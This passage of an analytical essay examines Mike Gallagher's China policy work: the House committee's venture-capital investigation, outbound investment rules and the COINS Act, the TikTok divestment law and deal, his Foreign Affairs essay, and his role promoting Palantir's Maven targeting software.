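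The totals have a similar problem. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, accounts for $1.41 billion of the $1.9 billion for AI, and most of its business is consumer apps. The chip total includes every Chinese chip company in which the firms invested, on the theory that any such investment helps China. Much of it also rests on estimates, because Walden reported most of its investments as ranges. Its chip investments alone could have been anywhere from $833 million to $2.2 billion. The committee's tables of companies with military links or similar security concerns come to much less:

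$351 million (AI) + $189 million (chips) = $540 million.

That is about 18 percent of the $3 billion headline figure. News coverage often left out this distinction. In *US lawmakers accuse VC firms of funding Chinese military-linked firms* (2024), Reuters opened by saying that $3 billion went to companies that support China's military and its repression in Xinjiang.

Even the $540 million counts the whole investment in a company, however small its military business, and includes shares that the firms later sold, so it does not measure help to the military. Estimating the military benefit would require knowing what each company built for the army and whether it could have found the money elsewhere. Some probably could have, since many also had Chinese state backing. But the committee looked at only five firms and received incomplete records from them, so total American investment in such companies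 was certainly larger. The committee also argued that the firms' advice, contacts and reputation mattered as much as their money. Lip-Bu Tan, Walden's founder, sat on SMIC's board from 2001 to 2018.

The firms replied that the rules and the mood had changed since they invested. Sequoia said it had entered China when American policies encouraged it to do so. Qualcomm Ventures said it had sold its stake in SenseTime, a facial recognition company, after the US government blacklisted it, and had since tightened its checks on customers. GGV said it had tried to sell its stake in Megvii, another facial recognition company, but found few buyers. It also said Megvii had described its technology as civilian in its share prospectus. GSR Ventures declined to give exact amounts, citing Chinese data rules.

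The argument about changed policy is reasonable for the early investments, some of which are 20 years old. It works less well for GGV's 2019 investment in Megvii. In a memo the previous November, GGV had noted with approval that China's police ministry used Megvii's products.

In its *Summary of Select Committee Investigation Findings on American Venture Capital* (2024), a shorter document for the public, the House Select Committee on the CCP claimed that 4Paradigm "created AI for the Chinese military's autonomous weapons systems". This went further than the committee's evidence, because the full report documents only the command software.

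### Controls on outbound investment

The investigation identified a gap in the law that lets Americans invest in firms on the Entity List. Walden put $35 million into SJSemi, a chip-packaging company, about a year after BIS listed it. The committee wanted Congress to ban investment in companies on the government's blacklists. It also wanted Congress to restrict investment across whole sectors, because a start-up may take on military work only after investors have helped it grow.

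The Senate voted 91 to 6 in July 2023 to make investors report such deals, and President Biden ordered controls on 9 August 2023, four months before the committee adopted its plan. Michael McCaul promoted his own bill for sector-based controls in response to the investigation, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *China Committee Slams US Investment Firms Collusion*. The committee's findings probably helped the case for legislation, but others had already begun working on it.

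The Treasury rule under Biden's order took effect on 2 January 2025, as the law firm Pillsbury's *Taking a Closer Look at the COINS Act* notes. It bans some investments in chips, quantum technology and AI, and requires investors to report others. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company developing an AI model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and they must report investments where the figure is above 10²³. The rule also bans investment in AI designed for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, regardless of how much compute it takes to train.

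Moonshot AI shows how much the compute limits allow. Sequoia's Chinese arm invested $30 million in this Beijing developer from March 2023, and the committee listed the deal as a concern. Moonshot's Kimi K2 model of 2025 used 32 billion parameters for each fragment of text and trained on 15.5 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, that comes to:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

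Based on compute alone, an American could have invested in Moonshot to build that model and would only have had to notify the Treasury. Moonshot's Kimi models now rank among the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company has turned out to matter far more to the AI competition than most of the companies in the committee's military tables.

Corporate structure creates another gap. Sequoia and GGV separated their Chinese businesses in 2023, and the committee warned that this might put some American money beyond the controls. Sequoia's Chinese arm is now a separate firm, HongShan. Sequoia announced the split in June 2023, before the committee began its investigation, so the investigation cannot have caused it. The Treasury rule covers Americans who invest in foreign funds, but it exempts those who commit no more than $2 million or get a binding promise that the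 fund will not use their money for banned deals.

Congress took longer to act. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed the legislation in 2024, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *New China Committee Report Documents American VC Firms Investing Billions*. A version was included in a spending bill that December but was dropped when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill. Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defense law on 18 December 2025, 20 months after Gallagher left Congress.

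The COINS Act puts the Treasury programme into statute, so a future president cannot simply cancel it. It extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and to more technologies, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It also authorizes $150 million a year for the programme for two years, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). The existing rule stays in force until the Treasury writes a new one, which it must do by 13 March 2027, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. In a statement quoted by the compliance firm Kharon, Moolenaar said the law would help end the use of Americans' savings to build up China's military. The law does not appear to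 contain the general ban on investing in blacklisted companies that the committee had put first.

### The TikTok law

TikTok was the only subject on which Gallagher wrote the law himself. He and Krishnamoorthi introduced the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 5 March 2024. They worried that ByteDance might give Americans' data to the Chinese government, and that Beijing might use TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the AI system that picks each user's next video, to shape what Americans see. The evidence was stronger for the worry about data. Leaked recordings of more than 80 internal meetings indicated that ByteDance employees in China had repeatedly looked at American users' private data. The US government later admitted in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

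The law names ByteDance and TikTok. It also lets the president add other large social apps run by companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea if he finds that they pose a significant threat to national security. A 20 percent stake can count as control. ByteDance had 270 days to sell TikTok, until 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well advanced.

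The law doesn't punish users. It works through app stores and hosting companies, which face a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user if they keep distributing or supporting the app. TikTok had about 170 million American users:

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion.

That is more than Apple and Google's parent company took in together in 2024, so neither could risk ignoring the law.

A sale of TikTok had to end ByteDance's control. It also had to rule out any continuing operational relationship with the company, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". Without this condition, a new American owner could have kept running a system that engineers in Beijing controlled.

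The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 on 13 March, eight days after its introduction. TikTok had urged its users to call Congress, and the flood of calls seems to have convinced some members that the app had too much influence. When the Senate moved more slowly, the House extended the deadline from about six months to nine and attached the bill to the package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which made it much harder for senators to reject.

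### The free-speech objection

Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the government was shutting down a platform where 170 million Americans speak and listen because it disliked what they might hear. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive even foreign communist propaganda. In November 2023, Gallagher published an essay blaming TikTok for young Americans' support for Hamas, which made it easier for critics to argue that he objected to the app's content as well as its owner.

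The law regulates who owns TikTok and leaves its users free to say what they like. The same people could post the same videos under a new owner, and American law has long limited foreign ownership of broadcasters. This is a good argument if a sale is possible. But China put recommendation algorithms under its own export controls in 2020, so Beijing could block a full sale and turn the law into a ban.

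The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and held that the data TikTok collects gave Congress good enough reason to act. The justices did not rule on whether Gallagher's other concern, manipulation, would have been enough by itself. China can also buy a great deal of information about Americans from data brokers, which weakens the data argument, but the Court did not require Congress to solve the whole problem at once.

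### The delays and the deal

TikTok stopped working in the United States late on 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after Trump promised to delay enforcement. Congress had passed the law by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but on 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He renewed the delay four times, and the law went unenforced for a year. He never made the certification that the law requires for its single extension. His attorney general, Pam Bondi, instead assured Apple, Google and others in writing that they would face no penalties.

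The deal closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture runs the American app's data security, algorithm and content moderation. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Emirati fund) each own 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit, and other investors hold the rest.

The deal probably meets the law's ownership requirement, but it is hard to see how it meets the requirement on the algorithm. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data under Oracle's supervision. Trump's September 2025 order approving the plan treated this as a clean break. That view is defensible if the joint venture received one copy of the code and now develops it alone, since ByteDance would then have no part in operating it. But the full licence terms are not public, and if the joint venture relied on ByteDance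 for updates or repairs, it would be cooperating with ByteDance in the way the law forbids. Moolenaar raised this concern when the outline of the deal emerged.

ByteDance also kept control of TikTok's American advertising and online shopping, and the American app still has to work with the global one. That looks like a continuing operational relationship, which the law prohibits whether or not it involves the algorithm. But Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had let the president decide whether a sale meets the law's conditions, and Trump had already decided that this one did.

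## The case for winning the contest with China, in print and at Palantir

Two weeks before he left Congress, Gallagher explained the purpose of his measures against China in *No Substitute for Victory*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 10 April 2024 (Pottinger and Gallagher, 2024). He wrote the article with Matt Pottinger, whom he had known since Iraq. They credited President Biden with a good start on China but thought he was throwing it away through "managed competition", the policy of competing while using diplomacy to limit the risk of conflict. They called this a method without a goal and wanted the United States to win.

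To Pottinger and Gallagher, winning meant that China's rulers would give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends in a hot or cold war. The rulers could do that and stay in power. But Pottinger and Gallagher also wanted the Chinese people to be inspired to explore new models of government, and they described the end state as a China "free from communist dictatorship". They denied seeking "forcible regime change, subversion, or war".

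Critics doubted the denial, partly because Pottinger said on CNN that a good strategy might lead to "some form of regime collapse" (quoted in Zakaria, 2024, *The dangerous new call for regime change in Beijing*). Gallagher has been more careful. But the denial was only about the use of force. Both men would welcome the end of the party's rule, and the party's leaders have little reason to care whether it comes by force.

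### What China wants

Pottinger and Gallagher started from the claim that Beijing is itself trying to win. They pointed to China's support for Russia and Iran and to a nuclear arsenal that had more than doubled since 2020. They also cited Xi Jinping, China's leader, who told Vladimir Putin on camera in March 2023 that the world was seeing changes unseen for a hundred years and that the two of them were driving those changes together.

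Paul Heer, the US intelligence community's top East Asia analyst from 2007 to 2015, thought they had misread Xi. Foreign Affairs printed his reply, along with two others and the authors' response, in Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, *What Does America Want From China?* Heer argued that China pursues power and wealth ruthlessly but wants a stable world so it can deal with its problems at home, and that its leaders know imposing their system on everyone else would be beyond their means. He suspected that Xi's remark to Putin was casual, or garbled in translation from Mandarin through Russian into English.

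Pottinger and Gallagher answered that they had checked the recording and that their translation of the Mandarin was correct. That answers the objection to the translation, but an aside to Putin is still weak evidence of a grand plan. Xi's speeches to his own party are better evidence. In one early secret speech, he said that capitalism would inevitably perish and socialism would triumph.

Scholars still disagree about China's aims. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan reached much less alarming conclusions in a recent article, which the Quincy Institute's *What Does China Want?* describes as controversial among China specialists. According to ChinaMed (2026), two critics objected that counting how often Chinese officials mention "the United States" misses the euphemisms they use to attack it. In his response to Gallagher's essay, the former Biden official Rush Doshi accepts much of its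 account of what Beijing wants and disagrees mainly about what to do.

### Détente and managed competition

In the 1970s Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger pursued détente, an attempt to draw the Soviet Union into a stable balance through trade, arms control and less talk of ideology. Pottinger and Gallagher argued that Moscow used the calm to build up its forces, back communists in Angola and Ethiopia, and finally invade Afghanistan. They saw the same mistake in 2023, when Biden sent five cabinet-level officials to China between May and August. In return he got a promise to resume military talks, some help curbing the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and a dialogue on AI.

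Gallagher also had a practical objection to cooperating with China on AI and climate while restricting its technology. In a May 2024 talk, transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *No Substitute for Victory*, he said that doing both confuses the national security bureaucracy and takes away its urgency.

Doshi replied that diplomacy had not softened the policy, since over the same year the administration had tightened the chip controls, created the first controls on outbound investment and signed the TikTok law. The timing of the chip rules supports him. BIS issued its October 2023 rules, which closed the gap Gallagher had complained about, a month before Biden met Xi in California. An administration that was holding back to win goodwill would have been tempted to wait until after the meeting. Heer defended détente itself, citing the historian Niall Ferguson's view that it had given the United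 States time.

Russia is a better example for Pottinger and Gallagher's argument. Biden warned Xi in March 2022 not to give material support to the war in Ukraine. Two years later, his secretary of state called China by far the largest supplier of Russia's war machine, and Beijing had faced few consequences for it.

They gave the AI dialogue one dismissive remark, that Beijing was already using AI to spread fake images and propaganda among Americans. The contacts did have one modest result, a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify the promise, but the United States seems to have given up nothing for it.

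### Does pressure make Beijing more careful?

Gallagher calls his central idea the "Pottinger Paradox", after Pottinger's testimony at the Select Committee's first hearing. He argues that the more one accommodates a Marxist-Leninist regime, the more aggressive it becomes, so candour and pressure are safer. In their reply to critics, Gallagher and Pottinger cited Richard Pipes, a historian who advised Reagan and believed that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only when it failed and began to worry about its ability to govern.

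Doshi feared that if Beijing decided Washington wanted to end the party's rule, it would have little reason to hold back, and a crisis might come before the United States had rebuilt its forces. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, both former State Department officials, thought pressure would strengthen the party by letting it appeal to nationalism, and would alienate allies who don't want an "us versus them" policy. Pottinger and Gallagher answered that Xi had already started a cold war, and that Chinese leaders had long believed the United States was holding their economy back, even in the decades when it was helping.

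The argument here relies mostly on the comparison with the Soviet Union, which only partly supports it. Zakaria noted that the Soviet economy had stalled by the 1970s but got a final boost when oil prices quadrupled. Moscow was very active abroad in those years, and it retreated after prices collapsed in the 1980s. So a weaker Soviet Union did become less aggressive, as Pipes expected, but the fall in oil prices caused much of that weakness. China sells almost every kind of manufactured good, so no single fall in prices could weaken it in the same way.

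Pottinger and Gallagher accept that Reagan made real progress only once Moscow had a leader he could work with, Mikhail Gorbachev, and they want Washington to hold out for a similar leader in China. ChinaTalk's *What’s the Endgame for US-China?* pointed out that Xi despises Gorbachev for letting the Soviet party die. It also said that Reagan's approach took the world to the brink of nuclear war in 1983, when Moscow was alarmed by a NATO exercise called Able Archer, though historians disagree about how close it came.

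Gallagher's own examples from Asia are harder to reconcile with the theory that a poorer China would be more cautious. At Hudson he said that China was far weaker in the three earlier Taiwan Strait crises, yet deterring it still took large displays of American force. He also cited the Korean War to show that such regimes tolerate losses that Americans would not. But China was poor and barely out of a civil war in 1950, and it still fought the United States. This history is a good argument for keeping strong forces near Taiwan, but not for expecting poverty to restrain China.

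People who served under Biden support the narrower claim that concessions don't lead to restraint. Ely Ratner, who ran Indo-Pacific policy at Biden's Pentagon, made that argument against President Trump in *Trump’s strategy of accommodation with China is a historic mistake* (Ratner, 2026). One can agree with him about concessions and still doubt that pressure works better.

### Rearm, reduce, recruit

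Pottinger and Gallagher wanted to raise defense spending from about 3 percent of GDP to 4 or even 5 percent. The American economy was worth about $29 trillion in 2024, so each added percentage point would cost about $290 billion a year. They also wanted an extra $20 billion a year for five years to deter an attack on Taiwan, including money for anti-ship missiles, cheap drones and launchers hidden in shipping containers.

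Doshi liked the Taiwan fund and thought it more achievable than the rest. On the money, Gallagher answered that the country should choose "guns over butter" and reform entitlements, adding that he was not speaking for Pottinger. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, puts the Pentagon's 2026 budget at $1 trillion, up more than 13 percent. That is still only a little over 3 percent of GDP.

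To reduce China's leverage, they repeated the Select Committee's proposals on tariffs and investment. They also wanted to cut off China's access to Western technology. They credited the October 2022 rules with slowing China's plans to dominate advanced chipmaking and proposed similar bans for quantum computing and biotechnology. They offered no separate plan for AI.

"Recruit" meant new trade agreements with Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and visas for defense scientists from friendly countries. It also meant enlisting the American public. Gallagher and Matt Pottinger liked the term "cold war" because it helps ordinary people make their own decisions, such as whether to open a laboratory in China or download TikTok.

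Zakaria doubted that any of this could contain China. It has about 20 percent of the world's GDP, against roughly 7.5 percent for the Soviet Union at its peak, and it is the largest trading partner of more than 120 countries. The United States might find itself containing China alone.

In a letter published in The Washington Post as *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), Gallagher and Pottinger replied that the gap between America's two rivals, the Soviet Union and China, is smaller than it looks. The CIA put the Soviet economy of the mid-1970s at 57 percent of America's, and the International Monetary Fund puts China's at about 65 percent. But the CIA adjusted for differences in prices between the two countries, while the 65 percent comes from converting China's output at the market exchange rate. When the IMF adjusts for prices, it estimates that China's economy is more than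 a fifth larger than America's. Gallagher and Pottinger may be right that China overstates its growth, but the overstatement would have to be very large to close that gap.

They also wrote that Reagan's European allies resisted him over Russian energy but followed him in the end. In the main dispute, the allies did not follow him. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments told them to honour their contracts, Reagan gave up within five months, and the Soviets finished the pipeline. Allies have been more helpful on chips. The Netherlands and Japan both restricted sales of chipmaking tools in 2023, so a coalition for a narrow purpose seems possible even if one for general containment does not.

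### AI as a race

Gallagher was already working on military AI while he ran the Select Committee, because he also chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. In July 2023 the subcommittee held a hearing on battlefield AI. That November he and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a joint AI working group for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

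His language became stronger at Palantir. In an August 2024 Nextgov interview, *Mike Gallagher talks priorities as Palantir's new defense business chief*, he said that militaries without advanced "algorithmic warfare systems" were disarming themselves. He compared them to an army with conventional weapons facing one with tactical nuclear weapons. The comparison is too strong, because targeting software helps an army use the weapons it has, and an army without it can still hide and fight back.

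That November, in Axios' *Palantir defense head rejects complacency in AI race with China*, he called innovation in AI a "human problem" of attracting the best talent, including from abroad. That is hard to reconcile with *Send Harvard's Chinese Students Home*, his Wall Street Journal column of August 2025. In a passage reproduced by the website Law in Action, he objected to special treatment for a country he called "dedicated to surpassing the U.S. in emerging technologies". His concern about espionage has merit, but people who earned their first degrees in China make up a large share of the best AI researchers in America, and many stay.

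In June 2025 he turned to electricity. Palantir had just signed a $100 million deal to supply software to a reactor builder, and Gallagher gave an interview to explain it. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Palantir's Mike Gallagher on the nuclear OS deal, NATO strategy* (2025), he argued that the United States cannot lead in AI without a revival of nuclear power. He feared that China would sell reactors to developing countries as Huawei had sold them telephone networks, cheaply and in exchange for control. AI does need a great deal of power, but a new American reactor takes more than a decade to build, so a nuclear revival will do little for the data centres that companies are building now.

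Later that year, Gallagher returned to the subject of complacency about war in *The October 7 Warning for the US on China*. He wrote that Israel had treated Gaza as a chronic but manageable problem until Hamas attacked, and that Americans talk about a crisis over Taiwan in much the same way. In a television interview that Fox News featured in *Palantir official warns of ‘new Cold War’ with China* in spring 2026, he compared the AI race to the Cold War.

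The contest Gallagher describes is closer to an arms race than to a race with a finish line, since stopping is dangerous when the other side may not stop. He seems comfortable with that. At Hudson he quoted a saying attributed to the strategist Herman Kahn, that an arms race caused the First World War and the lack of one caused the Second.

Zakaria had expected the essay's ideas to shape the next Republican administration. But Trump departed from them on chips by allowing sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China. Pottinger attacked the policy in Congress and, with Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan, in the New York Times, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2025). Gallagher did not sign that article, and any statement by him on either sale is hard to find. The 2024 essay suggests that he would oppose both sales, but that is an inference.

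His views on AI safety are also unclear. He led the committee when it asked for safety rules in December 2023, but five months later he cited cooperation with China on AI as an example of muddled policy. In the Nextgov interview he talked at length about military AI but didn't discuss pausing its development or how much control people should keep over weapons.

### Maven and the Pentagon

Gallagher wants the Pentagon to move faster. In *Big Ideas for America’s New National Security Team*, the Hudson Institute's transcript of a November 2024 panel, he prioritized the navy, long-range missiles and uncrewed vessels. He proposed cutting the Pentagon's civilian workforce, selling its golf courses and hotels, and letting it keep unspent money for commercial software or missiles that it could field within two years. He said anything slower hardly counts toward preventing a world war. He also told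 Axios that AI could automate routine work and free money for weapons.

Gallagher most wanted to spread the Maven software. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir* traces it to the search for a new "offset", a technology that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. Its first task was to pick out objects in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now puts satellite images, drone video, radar and the positions of friendly forces on one map. AI marks whatever looks like a target, such as a missile launcher. An operator checks the mark and nominates the target, the software suggests which unit could strike it, and a commander decides whether to fire.

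In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University found that an American army corps using Maven could run its targeting with about 20 people, compared with some 2,000 at a headquarters in the Iraq war. That would matter in a war over Taiwan, where American forces might have to find hundreds of moving ships and launchers in a few days. But Bloomberg reported the same year that the software identified tanks correctly only about 60 percent of the time, or under 30 percent in snow, while soldiers were right 84 percent of the time. The software's accuracy has probably improved since. A faster system also gives people less time to check each target, and they may start approving whatever it marks. The Brennan Center warns that reducing people to data points on a screen could make soldiers less sensitive to killing.

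Gallagher told Nextgov that he saw a "phenomenal opportunity" to put "Maven-like capabilities" in all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world. Palantir had recently won a $480 million Pentagon contract for this kind of work.

### The revolving door

Responsible Statecraft's *The last thing we need is a Palantir inspired foreign policy* called Gallagher's move to Palantir a particularly egregious case of the revolving door between government and the arms industry. It argued that Palantir wants to shape national strategy as well as win contracts, and that Gallagher's alarm about China helps the company do both. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that the company had hired widely from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress.

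Gallagher describes his job at Palantir as a continuation of his service in the Marines and in Congress. His views on China predate the job. He was calling the contest with China "existential" in February 2023, and his interest in Cold War strategy goes back to his doctorate. Palantir hired him at least partly because of those views.

That is a weaker defence of his views on how the Pentagon should buy software. One of his favourite reforms is to have rival Pentagon managers back competing versions of the same programme. On the Hudson panel he said he "stole" the idea from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, while he was in Congress and the two were friends. Legislators may properly take advice from executives, and no evidence has emerged that Gallagher did Palantir a favour in office. But he chaired the subcommittee responsible for military technology, took an idea about procurement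 from a company that sells software to the Pentagon, and joined that company two months after he resigned. The law barred him from lobbying Congress for a year, but not from dealing with the Pentagon, Palantir's main customer.

The age of Gallagher's views also doesn't show how freely he could change them now. Palantir earned nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025, much of it from the Pentagon (Yildirim, 2026, *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash*). If he came to think that the danger from China was smaller, or that Maven was not worth its price, saying so would hurt the business he runs. There is less reason to suspect his case for chip controls, because he made it before he joined Palantir and the company doesn't sell chips.

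He has also argued that the Pentagon needs more competition. In August 2026 it gave Palantir up to $244 million of work without competitive bids. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that the Pentagon told agencies in a memo to find uses for the company's software, and that the memo lacked the justification that the rules require for skipping competition.
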